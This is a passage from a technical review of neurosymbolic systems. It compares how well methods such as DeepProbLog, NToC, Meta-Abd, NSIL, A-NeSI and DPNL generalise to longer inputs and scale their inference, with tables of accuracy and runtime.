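| Whole answers correct | 95.0 | 88.9 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Expected from misreading alone | 94.1 | 88.6 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
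| Digits of the answer correct | 97.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 96.5 |

The first two rows agree closely, which supports Daniele and colleagues' statement that the system learned the rules perfectly. The test is fairly sensitive, because one wrong cell among the 200 in the digit table would give the wrong result in about one column in 200 and reduce accuracy at 15 digits from 63.5% to about 59%. The measured figure varied by only about 1.5 points between runs. At two digits, DeepProbLog with the full rule got 95.2%, so learning the rule barely reduced accuracy.

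### Searching for rules in a circuit

Liu and colleagues used a system called Neural to Circuit (NToC) in their tests on longer sums and the Tower of Hanoi. NToC expresses its rules as logical formulas over yes-or-no variables, such as "the first image shows a 3", and stores them in a circuit of additions and multiplications like the one in DeepProbLog. NToC has to learn its circuit, whereas DeepProbLog derives its own from the program.

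The search starts from a formula that permits everything and removes what the data don't support. For example, suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the answer is "yes" when the digits differ. The first formula permits all eight combinations of the two digits and the answer. The search splits the formula into separate cases, one variable at a time. If the network reads the images well, it will find two 0s in hardly any training example with the answer "yes", so the search deletes that case. After four such deletions, the four remaining combinations are the rule.

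The system counts how many combinations the formula permits and deletes cases to reduce that number, because a formula that permits everything fits any data but predicts nothing. It also measures the semantic loss, which rises when the formula excludes combinations that do occur. The search stops when a deletion raises the loss, per combination removed, by more than five times the average so far.

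The search alternates with training the network. While the formula is still loose, it may allow two 0s to have any sum, and a network that reads every image as 0 would then satisfy it perfectly. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding readings that fit the correct answer but not the other answers.

For addition, every system in the comparison received the images column by column, starting with the ones, and had 100 labelled digit images for initial training. NToC also had extra variables for passing information from one column to the next, with no indication that they were for a carry. DeepProbLog received the full rules of addition. The two systems without rules were an LSTM, a common recurrent network with built-in memory, and a differentiable neural computer (DNC), a network that can write to and read from a separate memory. All the systems trained on three-digit numbers.

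The next table gives the percentage of whole answers correct. It also gives the accuracy per image that would produce each result if misread images were the only source of error, calculated as the 2N-th root of the whole-answer accuracy. The rows marked "training" use digit images from the training set in new, longer sums. DeepProbLog ran out of time at 20 digits.

| System | Images | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Implied accuracy per image at 5, 10 and 20 digits |
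|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NToC | New | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 99.1, 99.1, 99.1 |
| NToC | Training | 97.9 | 95.8 | 91.9 | 99.8, 99.8, 99.8 |
| DeepProbLog | New | 89.7 | 80.9 | – | 98.9, 98.9 |
| DeepProbLog | Training | 95.2 | 90.6 | – | 99.5, 99.5 |
| DNC | New | 87.6 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 98.7, 98.6, 98.6 |
| DNC | Training | 93.1 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.2 |
| LSTM | New | 81.6 | 61.1 | 35.1 | 98.0, 97.6, 97.4 |
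| LSTM | Training | 91.9 | 80.3 | 60.7 | 99.2, 98.9, 98.8 |

NToC's implied accuracy is the same at all three lengths, so its rules do not get worse as the numbers grow. A fault that spoils a fixed share of columns would also give a constant figure, but the results on training images leave no room for even one input on which the rules always fail. At 99.8% accuracy per image, NToC gets about 0.4% of columns wrong in total, whereas always failing on one of the 200 possible inputs would spoil about 0.5%. Liu and colleagues also trace most of the errors to misread images.

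The LSTM's implied accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, so part of its error comes from the addition. The DNC's implied accuracy is nearly constant but lower than NToC's. It gets about 1.5% of columns wrong on training images, perhaps because it misreads some images, has learned a few cases of addition incorrectly, or both. DeepProbLog's rules are exact, so it must do worse than NToC because its perception network is less accurate.

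### More disks in the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi task, the input shows the disks on three pegs and the system has to predict the best next move. Each disk is shown as a handwritten digit that indicates its size. Three yes-or-no symbols can describe a position with any number of disks, with one symbol for each pair of pegs indicating which has the smaller disk on top. Before the main training, the systems learned to compare disks from 500 examples with at most one disk on each peg. Those examples had no lower disks, so they couldn't teach a network to ignore them. The main training set had only 1,000 examples, and the test set had 10,000.

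| Test | NToC | DeepProbLog with the true rules | LSTM | DNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5 disks, tested on 7 or 9 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 79.3 | 66.7 |
| Trained on 3 moves in a row, tested on 5 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
| Both changes | 84.3 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 65.4 |

The DNC almost matched NToC on longer sequences of moves, but it fell 19 points behind when the number of disks grew. The DNC had evidently learned features of the picture that depended on the number of disks. On all three tests, NToC was two to about four points behind the system that had the true rules.

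The test is easier than it seems because all the puzzles have an odd number of disks. In the standard solution, the smallest disk moves every other turn and always goes round the pegs in the same direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. A rule learned from five-disk puzzles therefore works unchanged with seven or nine disks. With six or eight, the smallest disk has to go the other way round, and a solver can't tell this by comparing the top disks. Solving those puzzles would need a rule that also takes the number of disks into account.

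### Learning an unknown operation from equations

Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to the facts that would explain it. In *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019), Dai, Xu and colleagues used abduction to train a neural network and learn rules together. Their system is trained on handwritten equations made of the symbols 0, 1, + and =, each labelled correct or incorrect. The plus sign stands for an unknown operation, so 1 + 1 might equal 1. The system has to learn to recognise the four symbols and work out the operation.

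At first the network's readings make no sense. It might read a five-symbol equation as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which no operation can explain because it has no plus or equals sign. The system then blanks out the readings it estimates to be wrong, here the second and fourth. It uses logical rules about the form of an equation to fill the blanks with + and =, and the result, 1 + 1 = 1, suggests a rule for the operation. The corrected symbols become labels for the next round of training. The system may revise only a limited number of symbols at a time, to keep the search small and the corrections close to the network's readings.

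The supplied rules describe the form of an equation and a calculation that goes through the numbers from the last digit to the first. The system still has to learn the results of 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, for which there are 64 possible sets of answers. The network's outputs can be matched to the four symbols in 24 ways, so there are 1,536 combinations in total.

Dai and colleagues trained one version of the system on equations of 5 to 8 symbols and another on equations of 5 to 26, and found no significant difference between the two on tests of up to 26 symbols. The accuracy of the purely neural systems, including a DNC and a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), fell quickly towards chance as the equations got longer. Forty human volunteers, who learned from ten example equations, also did worse than the system. They could tell the symbols apart but made mistakes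 when checking whether a theory fitted all the examples.

A yes-or-no verdict is a lenient test on long equations, however, because a network can misread symbols and still give the right verdict. A misread symbol nearly always makes a correct equation incorrect, but it usually leaves an incorrect equation incorrect. Suppose a network reads 98% of symbols correctly and half the equations are correct. It would read all 26 symbols of a long equation correctly only 59% of the time, but give the right verdict about 80% of the time. Dai and colleagues' result is good evidence that the learned operation works on longer equations, but weaker evidence of how reliably the system could write out a long answer.

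### Learning the program itself

In the systems above, people supplied the loop that moves through the input. Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, went further with a system called Meta-Abd, which has to find the loop as well. Its input is a row of digit images, and the label is their sum or their product. It has operations for taking a list apart, adding two numbers and multiplying two numbers, together with templates for the form that a rule can take. For sums, it learned this program, here in simplified notation:

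```
f(List, Answer)   if   List contains only the number Answer
f(List, Answer)   if   f(Shorter, Answer),
                       where Shorter is List with its first two numbers replaced by their sum
```

The program adds the first two numbers and then applies itself to the shorter list until one number is left. For products, the system learned the same program with multiplication in place of addition.

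To find such a program, Meta-Abd proposes a candidate and uses it to narrow down the digits. If the candidate is the sum and the label for three images is 6, no digit can be greater than 6. If the network gives a high probability to the first two images being a 2 and a 3, the third is probably a 1, even if the network's own prediction for it is very uncertain. The system scores each combination of program and digits by multiplying the probability that the network gives to the digits by a factor that favours short programs. It then trains the network on the digits from the best-scoring combination and repeats the process.

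*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar system, NSIL, to the same tasks. Meta-Abd trains its network on the single most probable set of digits, while NSIL trains on all the sets that fit the current program, so an early mistake does less harm. NSIL also reweights its examples after each round so that its rule learner keeps a program that works and revises one that doesn't.

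Both systems trained on rows of 2 to 5 images. The table shows how accurately they read single digits and how far, on average, their sums were from the true ones.

| System | Digits read correctly | Average error, 5 images | 10 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Abd | 95.3% | 0.51 | 1.30 | 6.59 |
| Meta-Abd, started with one labelled image per digit | 98.1% | 0.26 | 0.68 | 4.71 |
| NSIL | 98.4% | 0.21 | 0.55 | 3.96 |
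| LSTM | 9.8% | 15.30 | 44.31 | 449.83 |

The sum of 100 random digits is about 450 on average, so the LSTM did no better than if it had always answered 0. The other systems were off by about 1%, but getting close on average is much easier than getting the exact sum. With 98.4% accuracy per image, NSIL reads all 100 images correctly only about 20% of the time. The errors are about the size that one or two misread digits would cause, so they give no reason to doubt the learned program. Cunnington and colleagues compared NSIL only with the version of Meta-Abd that had no labelled images, which makes its lead look larger than it is.

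Dai and Muggleton also taught Meta-Abd to sort images of digits. The system could already generate all possible orders of a list, but had to learn what it means for a list to be sorted. It learned this from fewer than 20 sorted examples and then used it to choose among the orders. After training on lists of 5 images, it put 87.4% of the lists of 7 in the right order. NeuralSort, a neural method with a built-in sorting operation, did so for 80.5%.

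NSIL's most ambitious task was the hitting set problem, where the goal is to decide whether a set of limited size can share at least one element with each of several given sets. For the sets {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the set {1, 4} does. NSIL's learned rules don't specify how many elements there are or what the size limit is. Cunnington and colleagues count this as generalisation beyond the training setup, and the rules should apply to larger collections. But the test collections were no larger than the training ones, so their wider applicability was inferred from the form of the rules and not tested.

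### When the search for rules gets stuck

Learning the rules and the symbols together can fail completely, because a network needs good rules to learn to read the symbols, and a rule learner needs good readings to find the rules. In *NeuralFastLAS*, Charalambous, Aspis and Russo (2023) gave Meta-Abd and NSIL sets of three images of digits, a, b and c, with each set labelled with the value of a formula such as a + b + c. The systems had to find the formula. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new images of the same kind.

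| System | a + b + c | a × b + c | a × b × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Abd | 33.0 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| NSIL | 8.0 | 86.4 | 96.2 |
| NeuralFastLAS | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.8 |

Meta-Abd's result for a + b + c was an average over runs ranging from 2.6% to 82%. NSIL chooses a formula before its network has learned anything, and many formulas can produce every value from 0 to 27. If it chooses a wrong one, such as a × a + b, the network learns the wrong digits, which then make the right formula look bad. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure is easy to see, because the answers are wrong even on familiar kinds of input.

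NeuralFastLAS chooses its final rules only after training the network. It first works out a set of candidate rules that is certain to contain the best one, then trains the network on all of them at once, with an adjustable weight for each rule. As the network improves, the weight of the correct rule grows. On a + b + c, training took 0.8 minutes, compared with 18 for NSIL and 245 for Meta-Abd. The drawback is that its rules can't refer to themselves. It can learn a formula for three images but not the short program above, so it can't transfer to longer inputs.

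### How much the supplied parts explain

No system in these experiments learned its rules from nothing. The next table lists what people supplied, what each system had to learn, and the lengths used in training and in the longest test.

| System | Supplied by people | Left to learn | Length in training and in the longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable Forth and DeepProbLog with gaps | The loops, the order of the columns, the place of the carry | One column of an addition, or one comparison | 2 to 8, then 64 symbols |
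| Deep Symbolic Learning | The order of the columns, ten digit symbols, two carry symbols, the extra zero | Two tables of 200 cells, reading digits | 1 and 2, then 1,000 digits |
| NToC | The order of the columns, memory variables, 100 labelled digits | The rules for one column, reading digits | 3, then 20 digits |
| Abductive learning | The form of equations, a digit-by-digit calculation | Three results of the operation, reading four symbols | 5 to 8, then 26 symbols |
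| Meta-Abd and NSIL | List operations, addition, multiplication, templates for rules | Which operation to use, how to repeat it, reading digits | 2 to 5, then 100 images |

In all of these systems except Meta-Abd and NSIL, the rules extend to longer inputs because of the parts the designers supplied. The designers decided that the same step applies to every column, and the learned step has at most a few hundred possible inputs, which short examples can cover. These systems show that a network and a small rule can be learned together from weak supervision, which is difficult, but not that a system can discover for itself that a problem has the same structure at every length.

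Supplying the order of the columns is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the LSTM and the DNC received the same 100 labelled images as NToC, with the columns in the same order, but did worse than NToC at every length. A likely reason for the LSTM's decline is that it stores its memory as continuous numbers, in which small errors can build up from column to column. In a system with discrete symbols, the carry is either right or wrong, so slight uncertainty does not grow with each column.

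There is a stronger case that Meta-Abd and NSIL learned something about length. Their templates allow a program that repeats itself but don't require one. A program with separate instructions for rows of 2, 3, 4 and 5 images would also fit the training data, but it would fail on a row of 6. The systems select the repeating program because it is shorter. Generalising from 5 images to 100 therefore depends on a general preference for simple rules, which is a much weaker assumption than a ready-made loop. However, these systems are given addition as a finished operation, while Deep Symbolic Learning has to learn it cell by cell.

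Supplied structure also limits what a system can learn. Adding three numbers at once can produce a carry of 2, which a system with only two carry symbols cannot represent. Daniele and colleagues' experiment with 20 digit symbols suggests that a system could be given more symbols than it needs and learn to leave some unused, though they tried this only on single-digit sums. But larger tables take longer to learn. When Daniele and colleagues added an image of an operator to the two digits, so that the system had to learn addition, subtraction, multiplication and division together, the table grew to 400 cells. Training then took 9,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 for plain sums, and accuracy was 92.2%.

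A learned table is also more vulnerable than a ready-made operation to gaps in the training data. If no training sum adds 9 and 9 with an incoming carry, training never corrects the corresponding cells of Deep Symbolic Learning's tables, and the system will probably get that column wrong whenever it occurs. The error would affect about 7% of 15-digit sums and nearly all 1,000-digit ones. Meta-Abd would add the two 9s correctly without having seen them together, because a person had already supplied addition for all numbers.

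## The cost of reasoning over larger instances

A system can have the right symbols, read them accurately and apply correct rules, and still fail on a large instance because the computation does not finish. The risk depends on what it has to compute. Adding two numbers with known digits is quick at any length. Training is slower because it needs the probability of the labelled sum, and a direct calculation adds up the probabilities of every combination of digits that gives that sum.

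### Weighted model counting

The general name for this calculation is weighted model counting. A "model" here is an explanation, its weight is its probability according to the network, and the weighted count is the sum of the weights. Two digits that add up to 13 have six models, from 4 + 9 to 9 + 4. Two two-digit numbers that add up to 135 have 64, from 36 + 99 to 99 + 36. The worst case is a sum of all nines, such as 999 for three-digit numbers. The first number can then be anything and the second makes up the difference, so N-digit numbers have 10^N models.

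Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general. NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many such timetables there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in #P. Weighted model counting qualifies because it can be used to count the solutions of any logical formula. If each of the formula's n yes-or-no variables has a probability of one half, every assignment has weight 1/2^n, so multiplying the weighted count by 2^n gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast method for all weighted counts would therefore count the solutions of any formula quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

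The circuits that DeepProbLog and similar systems compile from their rules save work by factoring. The expression ac + ad + bc + bd takes four multiplications, while the equivalent (a + b)(c + d) takes one. A circuit that factors many explanations can be far smaller than the full list, and evaluating it takes time proportional to its size. The system can also reuse the circuit whenever the network's probabilities change. But according to *A-NeSI*, compilation can itself take exponential time and memory, and nothing guarantees a small circuit. Graphics processors can evaluate circuits faster, but Marra and colleagues point out that this does not reduce the work of building a large one.

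### Addition with a carry

Addition is not one of the hard cases, because the columns barely affect one another. All that the tens column needs from the ones column is the carry. For a sum of 135, the ones digits must add up to 5, with no carry, or to 15, with a carry of 1. The tens digits must then add up to 13 in the first case and 12 in the second:

P(sum = 135) = P(ones = 5) × P(tens = 13) + P(ones = 15) × P(tens = 12).

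Six pairs of digits add up to 5, four to 15, six to 13 and seven to 12. The formula therefore covers all 6 × 6 + 4 × 7 = 64 explanations, but it needs only 6 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 23 pairs of digits.

For longer numbers, a program repeats this step from right to left. Let F_k(c) be the probability that the last k columns produce the right digits of the sum and pass on a carry of c. Then

F_k(c′) = Σ F_{k−1}(c) × P(top digit = a) × P(bottom digit = b), over all c, a and b with c + a + b = s_k + 10c′,

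where s_k is the digit of the sum in column k. There are two possible carries c and ten possible digits a, and each combination leaves exactly one b and one c′. A column therefore needs at most 20 terms. Two 15-digit numbers need at most 300 terms instead of up to 10^15, and two 1,000-digit numbers at most 20,000. *DeepProofLog* (2025), which presents another system for logic programs with neural parts, uses this calculation and notes its similarity to the one in DeepSoftLog, a system from 2023.

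*A-NeSI* estimates that exact inference for 15-digit numbers involves around 10^15 options per query. That figure assumes the explanations are listed, but the carry calculation gives the same exact probability without listing them.

The cost depends on how a person writes the rule. DeepProbLog's list program turns each row of images into a number before adding, and after 15 images the running total has 10^15 possible values. A program that works column by column computes the same function but passes only two possible values from one column to the next. In the timing comparison in *A-NeSI*, each extra digit made DeepProbLog about 100 times slower, and it timed out at four digits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the images arrived column by column, DeepProbLog could still handle ten digits.

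Rewriting the rule helps only if the problem has the right structure. A program that works through a Sudoku grid row by row would have to store which digits each column and box already contains, which is far more than a single carry.

### Running the rule once

A trained system can often skip weighted model counting and apply the rule once to the most probable symbols, which *A-NeSI* calls symbolic prediction. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers this way takes 2,000 digit classifications and one ordinary addition, however the rule is written.

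This shortcut can give a different answer from the exact calculation. Suppose the network gives each of two images a probability of 0.4 of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 3. Adding the most probable digits gives 1 + 1 = 2, but a sum of 2 has a probability of only 0.16. The most probable sum is 4, with a probability of 0.33, because three pairs of digits produce it. The difference rarely matters for a well-trained digit classifier, which usually gives nearly all the probability to one digit.

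Using only the most probable state of each input matters more when many weak possibilities support the same answer. Suppose ten roads lead to a town and each is independently open with probability 0.4. Each road is most likely closed, so running the rule once on those states gives the answer that the town can't be reached. But the probability that at least one road is open is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%.

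When one run is good enough, training on small cases limits the computationally intensive count to small instances, such as single-digit sums, which have at most ten explanations each. Small cases also provide more labels from the same images. The 60,000 MNIST training images make 30,000 single-digit sums but only 2,000 sums of 15-digit numbers.

The advantage shrinks when the test problem is hard even with every symbol known. The table compares the two kinds of cost.

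| Task | One run with known symbols | Exact probability of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding long numbers | One step per column | At most 20 terms per column |
| Finding out whether a route exists | A quick search | Hard in general |
| Filling in ever larger Sudoku-like grids | NP-hard | At least as hard |

Many planning and scheduling problems belong in the last row. A model trained on small examples could interpret a large timetabling problem perfectly and still not find a timetable in time. But worst-case hardness doesn't rule out success. Marra and colleagues note that modern solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. Sometimes the length of the answer is the obstacle. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi has 511 moves with 9 disks and more than a million with 20. Liu and colleagues' system avoided this problem because it had to predict only the next few moves.

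Marra and colleagues also note that approximations that take little compute may be enough to train a network, but a system that must guarantee the safety of each action may need a much more exact calculation when it is in use. If the guarantee is a probability, the system still has to do the count on the large instance.

### Grammars and samples

Training on small instances isn't always possible, because labels may exist only for large ones, or the small ones may not determine what the symbols mean. Several research groups have therefore reduced the computation the count requires, so that a system can train on larger instances. In all the experiments below, the training and test instances are the same size, so the results show how large an instance a system can learn from. They don't test transfer, unlike the experiments in which DeepProbLog went from one digit to two and Deep Symbolic Learning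 went from two digits to 15.

*DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) replaced possible worlds with derivations in a grammar whose rewriting rules have probabilities. In one example, an expression is either a single digit or a shorter expression followed by a plus sign and a digit, each with probability 0.5. Each digit has a probability of 0.1. Producing "2 + 0" uses each expression rule once and chooses two digits, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0025. When the digits are images, a classifier supplies their probabilities.

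Each step of a derivation applies exactly one rule, so two different derivations never overlap. The system can therefore add their probabilities directly, without the correction that the burglar alarm example needed. It also stores the result of each intermediate goal and reuses it whenever that goal recurs. However, some derivations fail partway, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1. Correcting this takes a lot of computation, and Winters and colleagues don't do it because users often want only the most likely derivation.

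DeepStochLog was the most accurate system on short sums in the *A-NeSI* comparison but ran out of memory beyond four digits. It has to write out the concrete cases of its rules before it can reuse anything, and the number of cases grew exponentially.

EXAL, described by Marra and colleagues, instead builds its training objective from a sample of explanations, reweighted to correct for how they were drawn. For addition, explanations are easy to find by choosing a first number and subtracting it from the sum. The amount of computation then depends on the sample size rather than the total number of explanations, but the learning signal is only an estimate.

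### A network that approximates the count

A-NeSI trains a second network, the prediction network, to estimate the probability of each answer. To train it without images, A-NeSI makes up a set of digit probabilities, draws digits from them, adds the digits with the exact rule, and trains the network to predict the sum from the probabilities. The perception network then learns from real images and their sums, with the prediction network in place of the exact count.

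The prediction network writes the sum digit by digit, so for 15-digit numbers it needs 152 outputs instead of one for each of about 2 × 10^15 possible sums. The made-up probabilities also have to be varied, because accuracy at 15 digits fell to almost zero when the researchers used only the probabilities that came up in training.

After training, the system can answer by symbolic prediction or by neural prediction, which uses the prediction network's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct sums, with a separate training run for each length.

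| System | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI, symbolic prediction | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
| A-NeSI, neural prediction | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 54.7 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.9 | 96.4 | 92.7 | Did not finish |
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 | 95.2 | Did not finish | Did not finish |

At 15 digits, the learned version of addition was good enough to train the perception network but 21 points worse than the exact rule at giving answers. It also has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so only prediction with the exact rule could carry over to longer numbers.

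"Did not finish" in the last column refers to training. A DeepStochLog classifier trained on single-digit sums could still classify the digits of 15-digit numbers, and an ordinary adder could then sum them. By the compounding formula, this would get about 73% of the sums right (0.979^15), three points below A-NeSI's 75.9%. So for addition, training on full-length numbers improves accuracy little compared with training on single digits.

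The approximation worked less well on other tasks. When deciding whether a nine-by-nine grid of digit images is a valid Sudoku, A-NeSI was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and exact inference did not finish. Another task was to find the path with the lowest total weight across a map from the game Warcraft, after learning each tile's weight from examples of correct paths. A-NeSI found the right path on 95% of 12-by-12 maps but only 17% of 30-by-30 maps, probably because the prediction network was too inaccurate at that size. Adding a second, sampling-based learning signal raised the average on the larger maps to 68%, with six of ten runs above 93% and the other four at around 25%.

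The path task would suit transfer well. The perception network reads one tile at a time, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard fast method for finding the path with the lowest total weight, works on a map of any size. A network trained on small maps could therefore be tried on large ones without any count at the larger size, but the experiment used a separately trained network for each size.

### Lazy search with bounds

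Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, keep the exact rule and try to avoid checking most of the combinations. An early version of their algorithm appeared in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025). The algorithm assigns values to the symbols one at a time. After each step, a procedure called an oracle checks whether the values so far guarantee the labelled answer, rule it out, or leave it open. The algorithm continues only if the answer is still open. For example, if the label is 135 and the two ones digits are 7 and 4, the sum would end in 1, so the algorithm can discard all 100 combinations of tens digits at once.

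The search can also stop early with a guaranteed range for the probability. Suppose the label is 8, and the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and the second a probability of 0.95 of being a 5. The pair (3, 5) gives the right answer, so the probability of an 8 is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A 3 with anything other than a 5 gives a wrong answer, so the probability is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955. The midpoint of this range is off by at most 0.05.

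The next table gives the percentage of correct sums and the seconds of reasoning per training sum. The "time limit" version stops the search after a fixed time and uses the range it has reached. Scallop, another logic-based system, keeps only the most probable explanations.

| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0 / 0.030 | 87.4 / 0.48 | 83.2 / 6.1 | Did not finish |
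| DPNL, time limit | 91.2 / 0.006 | 86.4 / 0.027 | 82.7 / 0.27 | 72.3 / 1.9 |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0 / 0.48 | Did not finish | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Scallop | 82.6 / 0.024 | 75.2 / 0.95 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| A-NeSI | 89.5 / 0.021 | 77.1 / 0.022 | 65.8 / 0.027 | 70.2 / 0.035 |

Up to four digits, each system went through the training data only once, which explains why A-NeSI did much worse here than in the original A-NeSI experiments. With longer training, it reached 92.6% at four digits. At eight digits, DPNL also compares less favourably with A-NeSI than the averages suggest, because DPNL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs, compared with about 3 for A-NeSI, and A-NeSI was more than 50 times faster.

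The exact search is much faster than DeepProbLog, but each extra digit still makes it 13 to 16 times slower. At that rate, a single eight-digit training sum would take about two days. The carry calculation needs at most 160 terms for the same sum. DPNL has the advantage of not needing such a shortcut, because it works with any rule that a program can run on a complete set of symbols. With an oracle that used a logic solver, DPNL was slower on short sums but scaled better, and it solved route-finding problems on graphs too large for ProbLog.

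On the nine-by-nine Sudoku task, the version with a time limit got 75.7% right, against 72.3% for A-NeSI, when both started from a pretrained digit classifier. Stopping the search too early lowers accuracy, which on four-by-four grids was 53% with 0.06 seconds per grid and 88% with 0.08 seconds. On sums, less approximation was enough to make training collapse when the numbers were longer, which is also when approximation is most needed.

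### Rules about time

Addition problems grow in only one way, but sequence tasks can have both longer sequences and more complicated rules. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) varied sequence length and rule complexity separately. Their systems saw sequences of images, with three images at each step, and were trained only on whether each sequence obeyed a rule such as "every A is eventually followed by a B".

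The usual method compiles the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the sequence. The carry in addition can be tracked this way with two states. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, but the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the rule. Andreoni and colleagues instead calculate a fuzzy degree of truth directly from the formula. The table gives the seconds each method spent on reasoning in one pass through the training data, excluding the time to build the automaton.

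| Test | Direct fuzzy evaluation | Fuzzy automaton | Probabilistic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.16 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 200 steps | 1.57 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| One rule, short sequences | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Three rules, short sequences | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Four rules, short sequences | 0.07 | 4.9 | 10.4 |

All three methods took about ten times as long on sequences ten times longer. Going from three rules to four made the two automata methods 7 and 12 times slower but hardly changed the speed of direct evaluation. At 200 steps, direct evaluation also read the most images correctly, 95.6% against 92.2% and 95.0% for the automata. Networks without rules learned almost nothing about the individual images.

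The fuzzy value is not an exact probability, and accuracy depends heavily on the choice of fuzzy logic. With four rules and eight kinds of image, the network classified 89% of images correctly on average when the logic multiplied degrees of truth. It classified 20% correctly when the logic took their minimum, because each sequence then corrects the network's classification of only one image.

Each sequence length had its own 800 training and 200 test sequences, so the steady accuracy up to 200 steps shows that a network can learn from long sequences that each have a single label. It does not show that a network trained on 20 steps can handle 200. The same set-up could test this, since the network processes each image separately and the formula applies to sequences of any length.

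## More objects, deeper reasoning and new combinations

Long sums are unusually convenient hard problems because only a carry passes from one column to the next. Other problems grow less conveniently. A larger family, for example, has many more pairs of people who may be related.

### Families, graphs and stacks of blocks

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, tested what happens when the number of objects grows. Their system receives true-or-false facts instead of images and stores its rules in the weights of small neural networks. Suppose it has to learn who is whose grandparent from a list of parents. For every trio of people a, b and c, a small network takes in the facts about the trio and can learn to output a high value when a is a parent of b and b is a parent of c. The system then takes the highest value over all choices of b, which stands for "there is some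 b". Taking the lowest value instead stands for "for all b". The same small network processes every trio, so the number of weights is the same for 20 people as for 100. The number of trios grows from 6,840 to 970,200, however, so Dong and colleagues limit the method to fewer than about 1,000 objects.

The table compares the system's scores, in percentages, with those of a memory network, which has no built-in logic and looks up stored facts repeatedly. For the family and graph tasks, the memory network's score is the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing would give 50. For the last three tasks, the scores are the share of problems solved.

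| Task | Training size | Test size | Neural Logic Machine | Memory network | Training runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person have a father? | 20 people | 100 people | 100 | 65.2 | 100 |
| Is this person that one's uncle? | 20 people | 100 people | 100 | 64.0 | 90 |
| Is he a maternal great-uncle? | 20 people | 100 people | 100 | 81.7 | 20 |
| Are two points at most six links apart? | 10 points | 50 points | 100 | 67.9 | 60 |
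| Sort a list by swapping | Up to 10 numbers | 50 numbers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Find the way between two points | Up to 12 points | 50 points | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| Rearrange stacks of blocks | Up to 12 blocks | 50 blocks | 100 | 0 | 40 |

The perfect scores presumably come from the successful runs, and for some tasks most runs failed. Small instances can hinder learning, as in the great-uncle task. Few people in a family of 20 have a maternal great-uncle, so the training set contained few positive examples, and only two runs in ten succeeded. When Dong and colleagues allowed families of up to 30 people, five in ten succeeded.

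The tests also provide little evidence about deeper reasoning. Each layer of the system can carry out one round of deduction, and a person sets the number of layers before training. A hundred-person family has more uncles than a twenty-person family, but identifying each one takes no more steps. In the path task, the two points were up to five links apart in training and exactly four apart in the test. The block and sorting tasks have longer solutions at the larger size (84 moves instead of 12, and 45 swaps instead of 8), but the system chooses one move at a time, and each choice uses the same number of layers.

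An older system, ∂ILP, learns explicit rules that a person can read, and it also scored 100% on the family tasks at both sizes. It ran out of memory on the task of finding points with exactly two outgoing links, whose rule involves four points at once, and it could not scale to the last three tasks in the table. The rules it found transferred perfectly, but the search for them limited which tasks it could attempt.

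In one small experiment, Dong and colleagues added perception by giving every point in a graph an MNIST digit and asking whether the point was linked to a 0. After training on graphs of 10 points, the combined system was right 99.4% of the time on graphs of 50. This is an easy test of digit recognition, because the answer depends only on whether any of the point's neighbours is a 0.

### Crowded scenes and longer questions

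Perception has a much larger role in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system that answers questions about pictures from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. An object detector first marks out the objects, and a network turns each one into a list of numbers. Each concept, such as "cube" or "red", also has a list of numbers, and the probability that an object is a cube depends on how similar the two lists are. A second network, the parser, translates the question into a program. For "How many red objects are left of the green cube?", the program finds the green objects, keeps the cubes, moves to whatever is on their left, keeps the red objects and counts them. Fixed operations carry out these steps on the probabilities.

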